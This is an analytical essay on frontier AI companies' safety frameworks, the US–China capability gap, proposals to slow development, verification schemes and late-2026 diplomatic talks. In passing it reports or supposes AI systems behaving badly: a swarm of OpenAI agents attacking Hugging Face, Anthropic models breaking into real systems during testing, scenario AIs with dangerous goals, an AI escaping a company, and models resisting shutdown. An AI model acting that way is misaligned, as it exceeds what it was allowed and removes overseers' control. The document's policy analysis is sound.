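Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. The company argued that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

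The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July now separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of others from those it will take only if certain things are true of its competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also take other companies' models into account, in different ways.

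| Company | Circumstances | What the company does | What it would need to know about Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delays development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | What they have built but not released |
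| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, with delays if needed | Which of them are close, and how they control their most advanced models |
| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay | How well their protections work and what they cost |
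| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that another frontier developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards, subject to further conditions | How dangerous their released models are and which safeguards they have |
| Google | Similarly capable public models have few protections | May judge that releasing its own model adds little risk of misuse | The same |
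| Meta | Comparable models exist inside or outside the company | Tests them and uses the results when it assesses its own model | Which Chinese models are comparable, and how they perform |

Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and the doubling plausibly comes largely from automated research. Anthropic's commitments to delay therefore apply much more to future models than to current ones.

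Both of those commitments require evidence about every relevant competitor, so one company that is hard to observe can prevent either from applying. If Anthropic cannot tell whether DeepSeek is close to a highly capable model, it lacks clear evidence that it is alone in the lead. If it also knows little about DeepSeek's precautions, it cannot show that all its competitors are careful.

The difficulty grows with the number of companies. Suppose Anthropic were 90% sure, for each of the seven main Chinese developers, that the company would not soon have such a model. If these judgements were independent, Anthropic could be only about 48% sure that none of the seven would (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The figure would probably be higher, because the same chip shortage holds back all seven, but Anthropic would still need to be much more than 90% sure about each to be confident about all of them.

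Much also depends on the word "soon", which the policy doesn't define in months. If it means three months, a company six months behind hardly matters, but if it means a year, several Chinese companies might. OpenAI or Google would probably stop Anthropic from having a clear lead before any Chinese company did. Missing evidence about China matters more for the second commitment, because Anthropic could be satisfied with its American competitors' precautions and still know too little about a Chinese company's.

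Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to judge whether these circumstances apply without enough information. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models already make the overall risk high, it must describe what it knows about those competitors in a published report and get approval from its board and the trust that oversees the company. Readers of such a report should check whether it gives evidence about Chinese companies or assumes that they are careless.

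Anthropic also needs to know about China to assess security needs. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest plausible thieves outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. The level of security American companies needed would therefore depend partly on whether China had joined one and whether outsiders could verify that it was following the rules.

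OpenAI's clause depends on models that companies have already released, so it is easier to apply, and Kimi K3 is a useful test case. The July assessment is evidence that K3 lacked effective safeguards against offensive hacking, but it is less clear that K3 had High capability. OpenAI defines this for hacking as the ability to automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The simulated network that K3 broke into had no active defenders, and K3 did not have to discover the vulnerabilities in the exploit test because the testers supplied them. These results alone would not let OpenAI "rigorously confirm" that K3 had reached the threshold.

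Even if K3 had reached it, OpenAI could loosen its own safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than Moonshot's and share information to support that claim. Removing protections from a much stronger hacking model would probably meaningfully increase that risk. OpenAI could run its own tests on K3's weights to learn more. Testing a closed Chinese model would be harder because OpenAI could not switch off the model's safeguards to see what it could do without them.

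OpenAI's conditions may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September it was still working on a document describing its newer training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Google requires less proof than OpenAI. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider, among other factors, how capable other public models are and how well their developers protect them. It may also accept its security against theft as adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. Taken literally, that standard is very low once a similar open-weight model exists, because anyone can download that model's weights without stealing them. Google also recommends its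 own security levels, so it need not rely on this comparison.

Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models early in development and tests them alongside its own. If it chose only American models, it could miss the strongest downloadable models. Meta releases open-weight models and competes directly with DeepSeek, so it has a practical reason to include Chinese models.

Ignorance about Chinese AI can make these policies stricter or looser. A company that overlooks an unprotected Chinese model may overestimate the extra harm its own release would do and hold back unnecessarily. If it instead assumes without evidence that Chinese laboratories take no precautions, it may find it easier to justify going ahead. Companies are more likely to make that assumption when a Chinese developer says nothing about its safety work.

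Companies can also hold back without waiting for their competitors. Free Press Journal reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold. OpenAI made these decisions because of its own models' abilities and behaviour, so it needed no information about Chinese laboratories.

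### Claims about the whole industry

Google writes that its framework draws on the "broader conversation" about such policies. The footnote links to the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American companies founded. It includes nothing from China, although Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a framework in English nine months earlier. METR's list of published policies also includes nothing from China. Someone who knew only these sources could easily mistake agreement among Western companies for agreement across the whole field.

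Saying that the law now requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks can mislead in the same way. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. The estimates of Kimi K3's training compute are all less than a third of that threshold. K3 therefore probably falls outside the law even if Californians use it, as would an American model trained with as little compute.

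The EU's threshold is ten times lower. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and K3 probably exceeds that. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the law if it sells such a model in Europe, but it can show in some other way that it complies.

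OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how it meets Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents. Researchers who study these documents will learn how the law affects two companies clearly subject to it, but much less about how it affects Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an intergovernmental review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives more attention to China as a regulator. It discusses China's AI Safety Governance Framework alongside the EU code and a G7 reporting scheme. But it again counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The report warns that developers know things about their models that others do not, and that there is little evidence of how well most protective measures work in practice. These warnings apply to all companies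 but are especially important for Chinese ones, which publish fewer safety tests.

Forecasts can include China and still have little evidence about its companies. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American group, published "AI 2027", a scenario about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Both numbers are close to ChinaTalk's 2026 estimates of the actual gap and China's actual share.

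The scenario's account of Chinese institutions is more speculative. The government merges the country's leading AI research under DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. In reality, several Chinese companies were still competing in late 2026, and many of them gave away strong models. The scenario is mainly about secret models inside two companies, so it is a poor guide to the risks from models that anyone can download.

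DeepCent's AI also has dangerous goals of its own in both of the scenario's endings. The forecasters give OpenBrain's AI similar problems, so they are not assuming that only Chinese companies are careless. But they had little public evidence about how Chinese laboratories would control such a system, and they cautioned that their forecast was much less certain after 2026. DeepCent's behaviour is therefore best treated as one possibility, even though the forecast's numbers for chips and China's lag in capabilities proved accurate.

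### When studying American companies is enough

One could argue that safety researchers can ignore Chinese companies as long as the most dangerous capabilities appear first in American ones. The events of 2026 support this view. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. Free Press Journal reported that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. No Chinese company has reported a model as dangerous as Astra.

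Research on the leading American companies can also help predict what Chinese models will later be able to do. If an American model gains a worrying ability in April and open-weight models usually follow within seven months, defenders should be ready by November. The prediction could be wrong, because Chinese companies may lack the chips to keep up or choose not to build that ability, but it is better than waiting for the open-weight model to arrive.

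The most important question about misuse is when an attacker can get hold of a capability. To answer it, researchers have to look at Chinese open-weight models as well as Western ones.

Researchers who study only American companies also can't establish that those companies are ahead. The evidence of an American lead is strong for released models, because testers have compared American and Chinese products. It is weaker for unreleased models, which matter most for Anthropic's commitments to delay.

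If a Chinese developer automates its research six months after an American one but monitors its systems less carefully, the first serious loss of control could still happen in China. The Chinese developer's precautions may also be better than outsiders expect. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. Studies of OpenAI's models can help governments decide what to prepare for, but they cannot show how well another company would control the same capability.

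## How uncertainty about the American lead affects arguments for slowing down

Several heads of American AI companies want to slow frontier AI development, and how much they think the United States can safely slow down depends on its lead over China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known proposal in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop frontier AI. Amodei's two reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

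Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects still going at full speed will overtake them. In January he had ruled out slowing down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He later changed his mind for two reasons, neither of which was new evidence about China.

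### The lead as a budget

A simple formula shows what Amodei's limit implies. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and then works at a fraction *r* of full speed, while the follower carries on at full speed. The follower gains 1 − *r* months of progress every month, so it draws level after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

The table applies this to leads in the range that testers have estimated. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

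| Lead | Leader at 90% of full speed | At 75% | At 50% | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 80 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The leader can slow down a lot for a short time or a little for a longer time, but either way it gives up *L* months of progress by the time the follower catches up. Suppose the lead is four months. If the leader works at half speed, the follower catches up after eight months, when the leader has done four months' work. If the leader works at three-quarters speed, the follower catches up after 16 months, when the leader has done 12 months' work. The leader loses four months of progress in both cases.

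Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of four to eight months would be too short for the United States to slow down for a year and stay ahead. The plan therefore also needs a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement with Beijing, and Amodei asks for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and international talks.

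Others think safety will take much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show Beijing that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This plan depends little on whether the lead is four months or eight.

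The size of the lead matters more for the rules that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). One would stop companies from using a much stronger model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even a four-month lead would be longer than the first delay, but the second might use it all up. These are middle estimates from a model with wide margins of error.

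Many safety rules would reduce the American lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. If American companies worked at 98% of full speed as a result, a six-month lead would last 25 years. Someone who opposes testing requirements because of China therefore needs to show that the requirements would slow American companies far more than this.

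### Would China keep going at full speed?

The formula treats the follower's speed as fixed, but Chinese companies get some of their speed from American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage among the ways these companies benefit. They therefore think analysts should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, instead of how large it is now.

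ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. It estimates that without a leader to follow, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. This could make the American lead last much longer, because Chinese companies would have nobody left to copy once they caught up. In the most favourable case for the United States, the usable lead would be about 13 months, or 26 if American companies worked at half speed. That case is too optimistic, since Chinese companies would keep everything they had already learned, but six months is probably too low.

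Advocates of pacing should not count this benefit twice. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, their lead should grow, but Chinese companies will then have less to lose when American progress slows. It is unclear how well the blocking works. OpenAI says that its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see much of what a coding model does, such as the files it edits and the tests it runs, and that Chinese companies can train on this.

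American companies could also keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk says this would probably preserve the true gap, because Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to copy. But the strongest models would then spend longer inside the companies, where they could speed up further research, which is the process that worries Amodei.

A company that gives up half its computing power may also keep more than half its speed. The Institute for Progress estimates that computing power alone should put America 13 months ahead, assuming a roughly 16-fold advantage. That advantage is four doublings, so if each adds equally to the lead, each adds about three months. On this reasoning, halving the computing power American companies use would shorten their lead by about three months, after which it would stop shrinking.

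Avi Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, is more optimistic still. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could then slow to just over half speed without its lead shrinking.

If American companies had been progressing nearly twice as fast, though, the gap should have grown steadily. Instead, it has averaged about seven months since 2023. Copying may be part of the reason the gap hasn't grown that way. Parrack's estimate may also fit the near future better than the past, because computing power becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. Parrack warns that spies could wipe out the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or a company's methods. A slower pace would give companies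 time to improve their security.

Acceleration makes the formula less reassuring. American models have recently been improving faster, so a six-month lead represents much more capability than it used to. The follower could also speed up suddenly. Suppose that AI able to automate research triples a company's speed, and that an American company gets there six months before a Chinese one but then holds itself to half its old speed. When the Chinese company arrives six months later, the American one has made only as much progress as it used to make in three months. If the Chinese company does not hold back, it will close that gap in about five weeks. The lead would then last about seven months instead of the 12 in the table.

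This example assumes that a Chinese company would have enough chips to triple its speed, which is doubtful. But it shows why an American company might reasonably be more willing to slow down before research is automated than afterwards, unless it could see what its competitors were doing.

### How large a lead would be enough

People who agree about the size of the American lead can still disagree about whether to slow down, so measuring the lead more accurately would not settle their disagreement. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei treats a similar lead as time that companies could use for safety work.

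Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any measured lead would satisfy American policymakers. During a trip Qian made to Washington, several people said a bigger lead would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how big it had to be. Qian thinks the anxiety persists because people look beyond benchmark results to other supposed Chinese strengths, including talent, electricity, data and the adoption of AI across the economy.

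On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it doesn't cover engineers who never left, and DeepSeek has shown that Chinese companies can train excellent researchers at home. Qian argues more convincingly that even a real shift in talent would take too long to matter during a slowdown of a few months.

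China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and a company short of advanced chips and memory can't use spare power to build a better model. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person, but this matters less because a data centre needs spare power where it is built. Cheap electricity does help Chinese companies run less efficient chips. It could become a larger advantage if Huawei made many more of these chips, but that would probably take years.

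Data is a smaller advantage than it seems. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American companies train on much the same text. Specialised data for refining models is increasingly important, and Chinese companies still buy it from others.

Adoption is probably the strongest of China's supposed advantages. By mid-2025, nearly half of Chinese industrial companies had introduced specialised models or AI agents, according to an estimate by the research firm IDC, reported by the Azerbaijani news site Minval.az. In mid-September 2026, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. More importantly, pacing as Parrack defines it limits research but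 lets companies keep deploying existing models, so American factories could adopt AI just as quickly as before.

Qian's argument is strongest for a slowdown that lasts months. Over the many years Lifland has in mind, China could train more engineers and make more chips, so today's shortages would be a poor guide.

There is also a reasonable case for using a cautious estimate of the lead. American officials did not expect DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how good their unreleased models are. If Washington believes the lead is eight months and plans a slowdown that uses up six, but the lead is really four, China will end up two months ahead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for using it. Someone who agrees, and who thinks a lost lead could never be regained, should plan around the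 lowest plausible estimate.

Underestimating the American lead could also be disastrous if Amodei is right that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, because companies would give up safety work that they had time to do. Governments can reduce the risk of overestimating it by starting with a partial slowdown and measuring the gap again every few months. With American companies at half speed, a four-month lead should shrink to about two months after four months. Testers might miss a change that small in one assessment, but several in a row would probably show it, although they would not detect a strong model that a Chinese company had kept to itself.

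### Companies and the race with China

American technology companies have often used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety rules. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that said "America Must Win the AI War".

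These examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The article also reports that Scale AI and Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and that both won large contracts in the same period. Samm Sacks of the think-tank New America said it was "an open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done.

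This is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but it does not show that they disbelieved it, and the article accepts that some are sincere. It also does not show how many votes or regulations the argument changed. Executives may be right about China even when they are trying to win contracts.

The article also shows that people have used fear of China to support more regulation. The Biden administration restricted chip exports out of this fear, which cost Nvidia sales. Tarun Chhabra, who advised that administration on technology and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

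Anthropic has also acted on its concern in ways that cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies whose majority owners were based in China, wherever the companies themselves were located. Amodei's proposals would limit how fast Anthropic could develop its own models. Both make it more likely that the concern is sincere. The concern is well founded too, since the Chinese government said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies are only months behind American ones.

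Transformer discloses in the article that it has an indirect connection to this debate. Its main funder also supported some of the research centres that, according to the article, shaped Biden's policy, and the funder's former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

### The missile gap

Critics of the race with China sometimes compare it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. A Foreign Policy article, which Minval.az summarises in Russian, makes this comparison. In 1957 the US Air Force looked at what Soviet factories could produce and predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. That was several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, and Washington sped up its own programme.

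The prediction was far off, and the United States was actually ahead. In September 1961, after the first American spy satellites had photographed large areas of the Soviet Union, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles.

The Air Force confused what Soviet factories could make with what they had made. Predicting a Chinese lead from the country's electricity supply or number of engineers is a similar mistake. The Air Force also stood to get more money for missiles and bombers if its estimate was high, much as an AI contractor may gain from alarm about China today.

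But American analysts in 1957 could not examine the Soviet missile force, whereas anyone with enough hardware can test Kimi K3. Measurements of released models already show an American lead, so an error as large as the missile gap could arise only over models that companies have kept private. Underestimating China is also a danger, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed. And a thief who copied the weights of the best American model would have the model itself, whereas the Soviet Union could not have copied hundreds of missiles.

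The Foreign Policy article mostly argues that Washington is making a different mistake by paying too much attention to the best models while Beijing concentrates on getting AI into use at home and abroad, often with open-weight models that nobody can switch off. Developers downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times from Hugging Face, and within days of its release one of them had published a version with its safeguards removed. Pacing would delay stronger models but would not affect these copies.

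### Checking that both countries have slowed down

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would need some way to check on the other. Satellites settled the argument about missiles because launch sites are large and hard to disguise, but they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing.

Checks on an agreement to slow down would have to be frequent because the American lead is short. Suppose both sides promised to work at half speed and China secretly continued at full speed. In a year China would gain six months, which is about the whole present lead, so an annual inspection could come too late. With inspections every three months, it could gain only about six weeks before anyone noticed.

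The simplest step would be for each government to declare its large data centres and the number of advanced chips in each. Analysts could compare the list with satellite photographs, electricity use and sales records, and would no longer have to rely on today's very uncertain estimates of China's computing power. A government could still leave a data centre off the list, and that data centre might be enough to develop a model like K3 but not to overtake the Americans.

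Beijing might refuse because an accurate list would include several hundred thousand smuggled chips, and American prosecutors could use it to trace the smugglers. The list would also show exactly how far behind China was. Washington might worry that its own list would give targets to Chinese hackers and saboteurs. China's list would also have to cover chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, whose governments would need to cooperate.

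Inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips and read the records of how they had been used. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks, so it should stand out from the many small jobs of answering users. A limit on research alone would be harder to enforce, because a company could run many small experiments and describe them as ordinary business. More efficient methods, like those DeepSeek used for V3, would also weaken any limit on computing power over time.

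Inspections are probably the hardest measure for either government to accept. Records of training runs could reveal a company's methods, and some data centres do military work. American companies that accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models would be reluctant to let Chinese engineers into their buildings. Chinese companies would have similar worries about American inspectors, who might also find smuggled chips. Inspectors from other countries, or equipment that reported only a few agreed facts, might make inspections easier to accept.

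Amodei has proposed a version of this for individual companies, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could tell Americans whether the company was keeping its promises. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report unless its own experts could check some of it.

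Joint testing would be easier to start. Testers from both countries could run the same tests on a model before its release and compare the results. They would learn what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked, but not how fast its developer was building the next one or whether the developer had a stronger model it had not submitted. American testers would learn most about closed and unreleased Chinese models.

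Governments also have reasons to be careful here, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about how to make one, and a good hacking test may reveal weaknesses that the testers' own government wants to exploit. The two sides could begin with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model resists being shut down.

### US–China talks in late 2026

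The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not announced any agreement to slow it down. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both announced this. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

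On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly. The talks on testing could lead to joint testing. Bessent did not say whether the channel for reporting incidents was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

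Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no details of what these would require.

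Another round of the AI dialogue was due by November under the September agreement. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate round.

An incident channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped from a company in either country and began attacking computers in the other. But Washington would not learn from it how fast DeepSeek was training its next model, nor would Beijing learn whether OpenAI had kept a promise to slow down.

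Neither government has shown much interest in pacing. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). This is not surprising, because Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to chips while asking China to cooperate on safety. Beijing may see the restrictions as more certain than the cooperation.

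The dispute over chips continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and two Chinese ministries objected. China could also retaliate. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Beijing could restrict rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The United States may therefore struggle to extend its lead as far as Amodei would like. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
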